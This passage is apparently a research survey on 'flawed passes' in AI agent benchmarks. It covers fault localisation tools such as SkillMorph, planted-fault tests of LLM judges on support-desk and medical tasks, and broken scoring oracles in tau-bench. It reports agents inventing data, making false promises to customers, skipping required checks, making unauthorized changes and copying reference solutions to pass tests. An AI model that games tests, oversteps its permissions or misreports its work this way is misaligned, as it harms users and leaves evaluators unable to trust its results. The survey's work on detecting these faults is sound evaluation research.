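Yeh and colleagues define success by the final outcome, so flawed passes can enter the training data. If agents often make up facts in passing runs, OAT may learn to predict such steps and give them low anomaly scores when they occur in failed runs. In one version of the method, the threshold for flagging a step depends on the highest anomaly scores in a further set of successful runs, so an unusual mistake in one of these runs would raise the threshold and make similar mistakes harder to detect. Both effects are inferences from the method's design, but Luo and colleagues did find passing runs on MCP Atlas in which agents had invented data.

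*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) raises the related objection that someone has to verify the successful runs OAT uses, and that these runs may become outdated as agents and tasks change. Yeh and colleagues chose successful runs because they are easy to collect and need no labels for individual steps, so having to verify them would remove much of the method's appeal.

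### SkillMorph: recovered errors count as failures

A year after FAMAS, the same group changed how it treats passing runs. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillMorph, a tool for improving agent skills, which are packages of written instructions, scripts and reference material that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. SkillMorph looks for actions that regularly cause trouble, traces them to the passages in the skill that may have prompted them and rewrites those passages.

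In one example, a skill explains how to build servers that make an application's functions available to agents. An agent that followed it imported a document through one database connection and searched for it through another. The search failed because the database was in memory and private to the first connection. SkillMorph traced the mistake to a reference file that lacked a rule about sharing connections, and added the rule.

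To find suspicious actions, SkillMorph runs each task three times and counts the evidence for and against each action. In a failed run, every action counts as failure evidence, as in ordinary fault localisation. In a successful run, a language model checks the few steps around each action to see whether the action introduced an error, such as a failed validation. If it did, that occurrence counts as failure evidence even though the agent later recovered; otherwise it counts as success evidence.

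The researchers give two reasons for this rule. First, an agent may recover from an error in one run but not in the next, so counting the whole successful run as evidence of success would "exonerate the very actions that cause failures elsewhere". Second, even a successful recovery takes time that better instructions could have saved. Recovery is a useful skill, but it doesn't fix the instructions that led to the error.

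SkillMorph then adjusts the counts according to whether they have risen or fallen since the last revision of the skill. For instance, if an action's failure count on a task drops from three to one, the remaining failure receives a weight of two thirds, because the last revision seems to have helped. SkillMorph uses the adjusted counts to calculate a score in the same form as Ochiai, and finally adds up the evidence from all tasks.

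This rule is more precise than relabelling an entire run. Suppose the agent in the invented example reads the project's introduction in all ten runs. This action is harmless and has an Ochiai score of 0.632. If the developer relabels the three lucky runs as failures, the score rises to 0.837, because everything the agent did in those runs now counts as evidence of failure. If only the guesses in those runs count, the score falls to 0.478.

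But SkillMorph's rule wouldn't catch lucky guesses. A correct guess causes no error, so nothing would lead the language model to count it as failure evidence, and the package listing would still rank above the guess. The rule probably also misses errors that never become visible nearby, such as a false statement that nobody checks. It is designed for errors that the agent notices and repairs, and runs with such repairs are not coincidentally correct. SkillMorph therefore solves a related problem but leaves the one that testers have studied mostly unsolved.

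### What SkillMorph's results show

Ge and colleagues tested SkillMorph on SWE-Skills-Bench, which has 49 software engineering skills with ten tasks each. They used half of each skill's tasks to improve the skill and the other half to test it, then swapped the halves.

| Skills | Tasks solved at least once in three attempts | Tasks solved in all three |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.45% | 67.96% |
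| Revised by CAP-Evolve, the best competing method | 92.24% | 84.90% |
| Revised by SkillMorph | 95.51% | 88.37% |

On CannBot, a set of 12 connected skills for writing low-level programs for AI chips, the agent solved 14 of 15 tasks in all three attempts, up from 7. Developers of such programs also accepted six revisions that SkillMorph proposed for their skills.

These results show that the whole system works well, but not how much its treatment of successful runs contributes. The researchers tested three reduced versions on SWE-Skills-Bench, where the full system solved 88.37% of tasks in all three attempts. That share fell to 84.90% when the system ran each task only once per round, to 85.31% when it ignored the history of earlier revisions, and to 82.24% when it skipped the step that traces an action to a passage in the skill. They did not test a version that counted successful runs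 in the ordinary way and left everything else unchanged, so the effect of the new rule remains unknown.

There is reason to think the rule matters. With the original skills, the agent solved 333 of the 490 tasks in all three attempts. Under ordinary counting, a task with three passes provides no evidence of failure, so at the start about two thirds of the tasks could only have helped to rule out actions as causes of failure. Under SkillMorph's rule, each of these tasks can still reveal a weakness in the instructions. The missing comparison could have shown whether this leads to better revisions or mostly draws attention to harmless detours.

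### No direct measurement in agents

No published experiment appears to have measured how far flawed passes distort fault localisation in agents. Such an experiment would need passing and failing trajectories with their faults marked. Researchers could then rank the actions once using the ordinary pass/fail outcomes and once after correcting for the flawed passes, and compare both rankings with the marked faults.

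The closest existing data come from Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*. They collected 2,790 runs of agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. Language models proposed possible errors in each run, and human experts checked them against the evidence in the log. They counted only errors that affected the path to the answer, which excluded failed searches and recovered mistakes. Even so, 36.9% of the successful runs contained at least one error, and a method that treats every successful run as sound would misjudge all of these.

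These data also suggest that the most common type of error, a gap in the evidence, would be especially hard to find. Such a gap occurs when, for example, an agent accepts a claim that its sources don't establish. Runs with evidence gaps were less likely to fail than runs with several rarer faults, such as a missed check or fixing on one candidate answer too early. Evidence gaps would therefore tend to get lower suspiciousness scores than their frequency suggests.

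Whether that is a distortion depends on the developer's goal. A developer who wants to prevent as many failures as possible on the same kind of question can reasonably start with the faults that most often lead to failure. But one who wants agents to stop making unsupported claims would be misled, because a claim that happened to be true in the test may be false for the next user.

Wang and colleagues' collection could be used for a first direct measurement, since it includes six runs of each of 465 tasks and has expert labels for both successes and failures. But the six runs come from three models in two agent frameworks, so a ranking might partly reflect differences between the systems. Repeated runs of a single agent, labeled the same way, would avoid this problem.

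## Which checks catch faults that leave the result intact

To test whether an oracle detects faults in passing runs, researchers need runs with known faults. Labeling real runs by hand is slow and the labelers sometimes disagree, so several groups have planted faults instead. They change one step in a sound run and check whether the oracle still accepts it.

The method comes from mutation testing, which testers normally use to grade test suites. In 1982 William Howden distinguished weak mutation, where a test only has to make the program compute a different value where the code was changed, from strong mutation, where the output must differ too. If a planted fault changes that value but not the output, it is a case of failed error propagation.

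An oracle must also accept the sound runs, because one that rejected everything would catch every planted fault.

### A support desk with six kinds of fault

*trajectory-judge* uses a simulated support desk that handles refund requests. Its written procedure requires the agent to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and confirm eligibility. The agent must then refund exactly the authorized amount or escalate the case, and reply to the customer. The desk doesn't enforce this procedure, so it will pay a refund without an eligibility check, as a real payment system would.

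A fixed script that follows the procedure produces the clean runs. A program plants each fault by changing one step in the script's list of tool calls and executing the new list, so every tool result in the faulty run comes from the simulation. The test set has 100 clean runs and 50 with each of six faults, for a total of 400.

The main experiment compares eight fixed rules with the two LLM judges. The reply judge is given only the request and the reply, while the step judge checks the whole trajectory. Both judges use Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. The table shows the recall of each rule and judge, meaning the share of faulty runs it flagged.

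| Planted fault | Reply | Eight rules | Reply judge | Step judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | unchanged | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | unchanged | 100% | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | unchanged | 100% | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds an unauthorized amount | unchanged | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Stops before acting | changed | 100% | 100% | 96% |
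| Adds an invented promise to the reply | changed | 0% | 50% | 18% |
| None (clean runs) | – | 0% | 33% | 0% |

The reply judge seems to catch a fair share of the first four faults, but it can't have detected any of them. In these runs the reply is identical to the one in the clean original, so the judge received the same text both times. To expose this, *trajectory-judge* pairs each faulty run with its original and calculates the paired discrimination:

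Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

For the reply judge, Δ is zero on all four faults. Its recall depends only on the kind of case in which the fault occurs. The judge flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the refund period had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. An agent can skip the eligibility check before a refund only if it pays one, so this fault occurs only in cases that the judge tended to flag even when they were clean. For the two faults that can occur in any case, the judge's recall was 34%, almost the same as its false-alarm rate of 33%.

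The step judge flagged all 200 runs with these four faults and none of the 100 clean ones, so its Δ is 1. A further experiment separated the effect of seeing the steps from that of the instructions. When the judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, Δ fell to 0.69. When it saw only the reply but was told to check each step, it again couldn't tell the faulty runs from the clean ones.

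Seeing the steps didn't help the judge much with invented promises. In one run, the reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no tool had mentioned a subscription. The step judge found all six steps correct and declared the run clean with 92% confidence. It caught a promised voucher all eight times, but caught the other three promises only once in 42 runs. It had all the evidence it needed but rarely compared the reply with it.

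A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one, so its recall was 99% but its Δ was about zero. It still identified the faulty step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so it evidently detected some information about the faults.

Both models date from 2024, and a current model would probably catch more of the promises. The reply judge's zero would be the same with any model, because no judge can distinguish two identical inputs.

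Planted faults may also be easier to catch than natural ones. In 13 of the 60 cases that the 14-billion-parameter model handled itself, the rules and a check of the outcome showed that it had stopped too early. The step judge caught only six of these early stops, but 44 of the 50 planted ones in the same round of tests. A planted early stop ends with the agent saying it is looking into the request. In the real runs that the judge missed, the agent stopped just as early but sent a reply that sounded like a solution.

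### Skipped checks in medical records

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) applied the same paired design to MedAgentBench, where agents look up patient records and order tests or medication. The study used 416 faulty runs, covering eight kinds of fault, and six judges with 8 to 120 billion parameters. When the judges saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not detect faults that left the answer unchanged. When they saw the full trajectory, Δ rose to 0.75.

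Much of this improvement came from adding the record system's responses to the list of tool calls, which raised Δ by 0.39. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and lowered Δ for misreported medical values by 0.18, perhaps because the reasoning made the wrong values sound more plausible.

Ghafouri also compared the judges with the benchmark's grader and with a program that checks each run against fixed rules. The table gives the share of faulty runs detected for five of the eight faults, and for all eight together.

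| Planted fault | Benchmark's grader | Rule checker | Majority of six judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Ignored laboratory result | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Wrong unit | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All eight faults | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader caught every fault except the skipped laboratory check. In the 38 runs with this fault, the agent placed the correct order without looking up the result that justified it, which is weak coincidental correctness. The rule checker and the judges caught most of these runs. Together they detected 97% of all the faults without using the benchmark's reference answers.

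The judges sometimes identified a fault and still passed the run. Ghafouri read 40 verdicts in which a judge had called a faulty run safe. In nine of them, the judge's explanation included the fact that the agent's value contradicted the patient's record.

Faults of this kind were rare in unmodified runs. The rule checker flagged nine (1.5%) of the 587 that passed the grader. In each of the nine, the agent had correctly placed no order but had never retrieved the laboratory result. The checker can't detect wrong codes and misses most wrong units, but the grader would already have rejected runs with those faults.

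### Faults in how agents work together

Faults can also lie in a system's design rather than in a single run. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) made 1,084 altered versions of ten multi-agent systems, planting a fault in each with a single change. In one of the systems, a triage agent passes each customer to an agent that answers common questions or to one that changes seat bookings. The planted faults included a missing handover and a new permission that lets the question-answering agent change bookings.

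They gave each altered version and its original the same requests, three times each, and looked for differences in three ways:

- The structure check compares which tools the agents used, which handovers they made and which calls the system blocked.
- The outcome check compares whether the agents completed or refused the request, and in what order they took their steps.
- The safety check looks for a successful tool call that the original system forbids.

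With suitable requests, the structure check could detect 983 of the changes, the outcome check 1,010 and the safety check 177. Most of the 27 extra changes that the outcome check could detect made tools return errors or malformed data. The agent still calls the same tool but can no longer answer the customer, so the structure looks normal even though the outcome is wrong. The safety check covers so few changes because only two kinds of change make a forbidden tool available. The outcome check's total is probably higher than it would be if the check covered only the final result, because it also includes the order of steps.

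The choice of requests mattered more than the choice of check. The table shows what share of the detectable changes each set of requests exposed.

| Requests | Structure | Outcome | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modeled on a developer's quick tests | 72% | 73% | 56% |
| Modeled on a task benchmark | 56% | 56% | 50% |
| Random tenth of all possible requests | 49% | 51% | 40% |

An unwanted permission becomes visible only if someone asks the question-answering agent to change a booking, or if the agent does so unprompted. A set of requests with one for every permitted and every forbidden action exposed all the detectable changes. That result was guaranteed, because the researchers used the same requests to decide which changes were detectable.

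Ordinary requests exposed the removal of a prohibition least often, at 19% to 28%. This fault was less dangerous than it sounds because the tool remained unavailable to the agent in this experiment, so the agent could not make a forbidden call unless someone also granted access.

### Labels on real runs

For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 real runs. Five models produced the runs on HotpotQA and GAIA, where agents search for answers to questions, on BFCL, which tests tool use, and on τ²-bench.

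Two people labeled each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. The neutral label covers reasonable exploration, such as opening a web page that turns out to be unavailable. After an incorrect step, every later step that depends on it also counts as incorrect until the agent corrects the mistake. This rule is similar to the idea of an infected state in software testing.

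Incorrect steps made up 14.0% of all steps in successful runs on HotpotQA, 12.4% on GAIA, 8.0% on τ²-bench and 3.8% on BFCL. Successful runs on τ²-bench averaged 12.6 steps, of which about one was incorrect. Some runs probably had several incorrect steps and others had none, because one mistake can make several later steps count as incorrect.

The researchers then tested 20 models as judges. The best, a version of Gemini 3 Flash that reasons before answering, gave the same label as the humans on 81.6% of the steps. In 65.8% of the runs, it found the first incorrect step or correctly reported that there was none. The judges tended to call too many steps correct, which is the most harmful bias when looking for flawed passes. They also had trouble with neutral steps, whose value often becomes clear only later in the run.

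Imperfect step labels can still be useful. In a separate test, five models each picked the best of eight attempts at GAIA questions. All five picked a correct attempt more often, by 2 to 15 percentage points, when they considered step labels as well as their verdict on the final answer.

### Faults in the oracle itself

An oracle is usually a program too, and it can contain faults. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found one in τ-bench's scoring function. The function calculates the expected result by resetting the database and running the reference solution there, but it never restores the agent's version. The verdict is still correct because the function records the agent's final state before the reset. The benchmark's own software uses this verdict and doesn't read the database again.

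Chen's evaluation software, however, scored each run separately after the conversation ended. By then the database contained the reference solution, so nearly every run seemed to match it, and even an agent that did none of the task would have passed the database check.

The scoring function is an example of strong coincidental correctness. It omits a restore step, which corrupts the database but never affects the verdict in the benchmark's own software. The fault caused a failure only when another program later read the same database.

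Chen corrected the scores of 4,320 saved runs by replaying their tool calls on a clean database. The replay reproduced all 33,402 recorded tool results exactly. Success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, with drops of 24 to 34 percentage points by agent. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had originally led by 0.3 points, a margin too small to be meaningful, but after the correction it was third of four, 8.8 points behind the new leader.

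Chen also planted seven kinds of fault in scoring functions and tested whether eight checks would detect them. The checks caught 54 of the 57 faulty versions that behaved differently from the correct one, and all three misses involved a function that hid its own errors. Several of the checks are easy enough to run on any benchmark that allows them. For example, a developer can score the same run twice to see whether the verdict changes, or confirm that the reference solution passes and an agent that does nothing fails.

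τ-bench is not the only benchmark with a faulty oracle. *Veritas* (2026) tested the official scoring programs for 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, and 27 of them accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the scoring programs of a benchmark that its researchers were building themselves. One task, on fluid dynamics, gave full marks to a 134-line program that skipped the simulation and simply evaluated formulas from the task's own description.

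### What each check sees, misses and costs

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses | Cost and risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| More test inputs | Lucky guesses and missing cases | Faults that none of the inputs trigger | Full agent runs for every input |
| Fuller comparison of states | Unrequested changes to files or records | Skipped checks, forbidden reading and false statements | Cheap to run, but can reject other valid results |
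| Checks at intermediate points | Forbidden actions, even if later steps hide them | Faults between the chosen points | Cheap to run, but someone has to choose the points |
| Rules over the trajectory | Missing steps, invented inputs and wrong amounts | Anything that no rule describes | Almost free, but strict rules reject valid routes |
| Step-by-step judge | Faults that nobody wrote a rule for | Many false statements, and events missing from the log | Seconds to minutes per run, and some false alarms |
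| Comparison with known good runs | Unusual behavior | Faults that the good runs share | Needs verified runs and penalizes new routes |

More test inputs are the best way to expose a lucky guess, as with the numeric password in the Django task, but agent runs are expensive. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that it takes about 100 runs of a scenario to detect a drop of 10 percentage points in the success rate. For 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 per run, one round of tests would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj proposes comparing features of the trajectories, such as the pattern of tool use, with those of earlier runs. In experiments with five models, this method detected a decline in an agent's behavior 86% of the time in conditions where pass/fail results never did. Like AgentLens's tree of earlier solutions, it may mistake unusual but valid behavior for a fault.

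Comparing states can reveal only the changes that the environment saves. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), MedAgentBench doesn't save the agent's orders, so its grader can check whether the agent sent the right request but not whether a patient's record changed.

Rules are fast and consistent, but a rule that is too specific can reject good work. The eight rules in *trajectory-judge* missed runs in which the agent looked up the order twice and never read the policy. A ninth rule, which required the exact sequence of steps in the script, caught all 50 of these runs and flagged none of the clean ones. But when the model handled cases itself, this rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other checks had passed.

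Seventeen of these 27 runs may have been unsound, because the agent escalated the case without checking the customer's eligibility. The procedure requires this check before any money moves but is unclear about whether it's also required before escalating. The other ten runs contained all the required steps in the right order but repeated one, usually the escalation. A looser rule that allows extra steps would accept those ten. The clean runs couldn't have revealed the problem, because they all came from the script the rule was based on.

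A judge that reads both the trajectory and the final state can catch faults that are not visible in either alone. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has to track a user's spending and update a report. The assistant replies that the report is up to date. The saved report lists $1,147 spent at Amazon, but the account data in the trajectory shows $1,832.48.

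Their tool, Sauron, uses small queries to search the trajectory and final state for evidence instead of reading everything at once. It checks each claim against its source before using it in a verdict, a step that the judge of the invented promises usually skipped. On 637 pairs of faulty and clean runs, Sauron caught 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean runs. Sanayei and colleagues planted the faults themselves, so these figures may overstate how well it handles natural faults.

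They also compared the cost of several judges on 100 long runs by a personal assistant, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model. The F1 scores are for requirements about the agent's steps.

| Judge | What it reads | Cost per run | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | Reply | $0.76 | 0.77 |
| Sauron | Final state and trajectory | $2.98 | 0.97 |
| Gandalf | Final state | $3.88 | 0.90 |
| Archipelago | Changes in the state | $20.58 | 0.88 |

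Sauron was cheaper and more accurate than the two judges that read only the state, so reading more evidence doesn't have to cost more. Checking would still add about $3 to the cost of each run.

False alarms may be the larger problem when faults are rare. Ghafouri calculates that only a quarter of the best judge's alarms would be correct if 1% of runs were faulty, and 63% if 5% were. Even the step judge that flagged none of the 100 clean runs in *trajectory-judge* could have an actual false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, almost half of its alarms would be false if 5% of runs were faulty. A developer who automatically rejects every flagged run would therefore discard many sound ones.

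## What the cases share and what they do to capability estimates

In each case so far, the oracle checked one part of a run and the fault was in another. The cases differ in where the fault was and whether the product was still correct.

| Case | What the oracle checked | What it missed | Was the product right? | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java bugs (Abou Assi and colleagues) | Assertions in developers' tests | Corrupted internal state | As far as the assertions tested it | 38% | Test runs that executed the bug |
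| SWE-bench Verified (Yu and colleagues) | Hidden tests | Wrong or incomplete code | No | 19.78% | Passing patches |
| SWE-bench Verified (Sahoo and colleagues) | Hidden tests | A disorderly or unusual route | Usually | 10.7% | Passing runs |
| τ-bench (Cao and colleagues) | Final database and required text | Broken rules and false statements | The database was, but not always what the customer heard | 27–78% | Successful runs of each model |
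| SINGED (Xu and colleagues) | Output file | Forbidden side effects | The file was | 11.8% | Runs with a correct output |
| SWE-bench Pro (Luo and colleagues) | Hidden tests | Use of the reference solution and other exploits | Usually | 0–73% | Matched tasks that each model passed |

### Why the percentages can't be averaged or ranked

An average of 10.7%, 19.78% and 27–78% would not describe any real set of runs, because each study counted something different. Yu and colleagues counted patches that failed stricter tests, which treat the developers' fix as correct. Sahoo and colleagues counted runs with low scores on a metric that mostly measures resemblance to earlier solutions. Cao and colleagues counted runs that violated at least one of six conditions.

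The two figures for SWE-bench Verified can't be added together either. A patch that fixes half of a problem could appear in both counts.

AgentPex extracted 104 rules from the instructions for τ-bench's airline agent, while SWE-bench Verified has no rules about how to find a fix. An agent with more rules has more opportunities to break one, so the higher figures for τ-bench don't show that customer-service agents are more careless than coding agents. The choice of rules probably also explains much of the gap between the 83% that Sharma and colleagues found and the IBM study's 8% to 17%.

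The denominators differ too. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. Only the second figure can correct a success rate, because the first includes runs that had already failed.

### Correcting a score

Suppose an agent passes a share p of its runs. A share u of those passes is flawed, and a share v of the fails is wrong because the agent had in fact solved the task. The runs that deserve credit are the sound passes, p(1 − u), and the false fails, (1 − p)v:

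adjusted score = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)v

Suppose two agents have no false fails, so v = 0. Agent A passes 80% of its runs, but 25% of those passes are flawed, so its corrected pass rate is 60%. Agent B passes 72%, and 5% of those passes are flawed, so its corrected rate is 68.4%. The correction turns A's 8-point lead into an 8.4-point deficit.

If both agents had the same u, both scores would shrink by the same factor and the order would stay the same. An average rate of flawed passes therefore can't correct a leaderboard. The results of Yu and colleagues illustrate this:

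| Agent | Original score | Corrected with the average rate (19.78%) | Actual score with stricter tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 63.2% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 62.1% | 65.4% |

The new tests rejected 21% of TRAE's passing patches but less than 16% of live-SWE-agent's. TRAE fell from first place to fifth, and live-SWE-agent rose from second to first. If the tests had rejected both agents' patches at the average rate, TRAE would still be ahead.

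Mistral and Kimi also swapped places on τ-bench's retail tasks when Cao and colleagues counted only runs without violations. Subtracting the Lucky Passes from the eight models' scores would change the ranking less, swapping only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex. Sahoo and colleagues report that some models move by up to five places, but they ranked the models by the average quality of their passing runs, which ignores how often each model passes.

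The number of rank changes can also be misleading when many agents have similar scores. All 30 agents changed places under the SWE-ABS tests, but 24 of them also did under the UTBoost tests, which lowered scores by only 0.7 points on average. The rank correlation between the old and new order distinguishes the two cases better, since it was 0.98 for UTBoost and 0.82 for SWE-ABS.

The formula counts every flawed pass as a failure, so it can underestimate how well the agent would do if it couldn't take the faulty route. Subtracting every copied pass in Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro would lower Claude Opus 4.8's score to about 32%, but the model scored 73.0% when Cursor blocked access to the fixes.

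### Fails that should have been passes

Most research on flawed passes leaves out v, which can make scores look more inflated than they are. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. In these benchmarks, agents operate websites, office software or a desktop computer. Two language models judged every run from its actions, reasoning and screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those the models disagreed on.

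Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were judged wrong. In 16 cases (10.7%), the benchmark's check rejected a correct solution, such as an accurate list of five book recommendations from a forum. The other seven cases were broken tasks. One required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data, and others led to search engines that blocked the agent with a CAPTCHA.

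Only the 16 solved tasks belong in v. An agent that ran into a CAPTCHA didn't solve the task, so it shouldn't get credit, but the failure is weak evidence about its ability. Evaluators should remove or repair such tasks instead. *AgentSuite* presents an automated audit for this purpose that looks for mismatches between a task's request, tools, expected answer and scoring rules.

The rate of false fails varied by benchmark, though the samples are so small that the differences are uncertain. Dong and colleagues found five among 23 failures on WebArena, which tests agents on websites, and eight among 57 on OSWorld, which tests them on a desktop computer, but none among 24 on WorkArena. The results also depend on who reviews the runs. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of verdicts called wrong ranged from 7.7% for one of the language models to 20.2% for one of the human groups.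 Without screenshots, the two models found about half as many false fails.

Zhu and colleagues also estimated, in their summary *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, that outdated checks made agents' scores on OSWorld 28 percentage points too low. In one task, the check looked for a page element called "search-date" that the website had since removed, so it rejected correct actions.

This is much more than is possible under Dong and colleagues' figures. If 14% of the failures on OSWorld are false, the correction can't exceed 14 points, even for an agent that is marked as failing every task. One likely reason for the difference is that Dong and colleagues took their runs from OSWorld-Verified, a version with improved tasks and checks.

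False fails matter most when scores are low, because there are more failures to correct. With v at 10.7%, an agent that passes 30% of its runs would gain 7.5 points, while one that passes 90% would gain about one. Flawed passes have the opposite pattern. The two errors cancel out when

p × u = (1 − p) × v

If u were 11%, the lower estimate of wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified, and v were 10.7%, this would happen at a pass rate of about 49%. These two rates come from different benchmarks, so the exact figure means little. But if the rates stay roughly constant as agents improve, a benchmark that at first underestimates the agents' ability will later overestimate it.

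A single benchmark can both reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. WebArena rejected the correct list of books, but it also accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as the length of a route when the answer was 63 minutes. Dong and colleagues didn't examine any passing runs, so their audit can't show whether the scores on these five benchmarks are too low or too high overall.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

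Few evaluators can read every passing run, so they often estimate u with an LLM judge. The share of runs that the judge flags is not the share that is flawed, because the judge misses some faults and flags some sound runs. If s is the true share of flawed runs, then

flagged share = s × recall + (1 − s) × false-alarm rate

and solving for s gives

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

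This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 and long used in epidemiology to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it when language models grade other models' answers. An evaluator first measures the judge's error rates on a calibration set, a sample with known labels.

The reply judge in *trajectory-judge* had a recall of 0.613 and a false-alarm rate of 0.33. If it flagged 40% of an agent's passing runs, the estimate would be

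(0.40 − 0.33) / (0.613 − 0.33) = 0.07 / 0.283 ≈ 25%

So the raw figure of 40% would be far too high. But the 25% is not reliable either, for several reasons.

One problem is that the judge's recall is too close to its false-alarm rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that recall must be higher. The formula divides by zero when the two are equal and magnifies small errors when they are close. The false-alarm rate of 0.33 comes from 100 clean runs and has a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.43. The estimate would be 43% at the low end of that interval and negative, which is impossible, at the high end.

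Agent A in the example above had a u of 25%. If that figure had come from this judge, A's adjusted score could be anywhere from about 46% to 80%. Agent B's 68.4% lies within this range, so nobody could say which agent was better.

The recall must also be measured on the kind of fault being counted. The 0.613 is an average over all the planted faults, including those that led to a wrong refund or no refund. A passing run contains only faults that leave the outcome intact, and the judge's recall on those faults was 0.451. With that value, the estimate rises from 25% to 58%.

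Even the lower recall overstates what the judge can detect, because most of these faults left the reply unchanged, and in those cases the judge's flags depended only on the kind of request. The formula's result would therefore depend mostly on which requests the agent had received.

Error rates can also change with the software. In *trajectory-judge*, the judge flagged 33 of 100 clean runs with one version of the program that runs the model, and 23 of the same 100 with a newer version. An evaluator would have to recalibrate the judge after such an update.

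A judge may also assess one agent more accurately than another, which can distort comparisons between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this with judges that marked exam answers by two models. On biology questions, one judge accepted correct answers more often than incorrect ones by 38 percentage points for the first model, but by only 9 for the second. Applying the same calibration to both models can then reverse their ranking, and in one case the result confidently favored the less accurate model.

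Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before trusting a comparison. A method called PPI++ was also more stable in the simulations. Applied to flawed passes, it starts with the share that people found in a sample of an agent's runs:

estimate = flawed share in the sample + λ × (flagged share in all runs − flagged share in the sample)

The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate rests on the human labels alone.

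The simple correction works reasonably well with a good judge. The step judge in *trajectory-judge* had a recall of 0.766 for faults that left the outcome intact, and its false-alarm rate was probably between 0 and 0.036. If it flagged 10% of passing runs, the corrected estimate of the share with faults would be between 9% and 13%. That range doesn't include the uncertainty in the recall, which might be lower for natural faults than for planted ones.

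### Three claims that a score may support

The right value of u also depends on whether someone wants to conclude from the score that the product is right, that the agent can do the task properly, or that it will do so again. The success rates for these can differ widely. On τ-bench's shop tasks, 79% of GPT-5's runs passed and 58% passed without a violation, but only 24% of the tasks had four violation-free passes in four attempts.

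**The product is right.** False passes, such as the wrong patches that SWE-ABS exposed, contradict this claim. They also leave the other two claims unsupported, since an agent that delivers a wrong patch hasn't shown that it can do the task. False price quotes in customer service do the same. Unrequested changes, such as a duplicate payment request, undermine this claim when the product includes the state of the user's accounts or files.

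**The agent can do the task properly.** Skipped identity checks and tools that secretly send data undermine this claim even if the requested result is correct. Lucky Passes undermine it only where the task requires an orderly process, and SWE-bench Verified doesn't require one. Copied fixes undermine it if the benchmark is meant to measure whether the agent can solve the problem itself.

Finding a copied fix in an agent's log doesn't prove that the agent needed it. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) tested this by changing what the agent could find. The agent had only the permitted information in one condition, could also find the correct answer in a second, and could find a wrong answer in the same source in a third. In one set of tests, agents scored 19 to 26 percentage points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one. The source looked the same in both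 conditions, so the difference came from the answer itself. This design can show how much a group of scores depends on available answers, but not whether a particular run would have succeeded without them.

**The agent will do so again.** Lucky guesses weaken this claim most. Repeated attempts can reveal them, but not a mistake that the agent makes every time without failing the task, such as canceling flights without checking the booking date. Finding that kind of mistake requires testing the agent on a different input.

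Safe behavior can depend on test conditions in the same way. Seven models never ran the harmful tool in the original SINGED test. Repeating that test would have produced more safe passes, but it wouldn't have shown that these models sometimes run the tool when they have no alternative.
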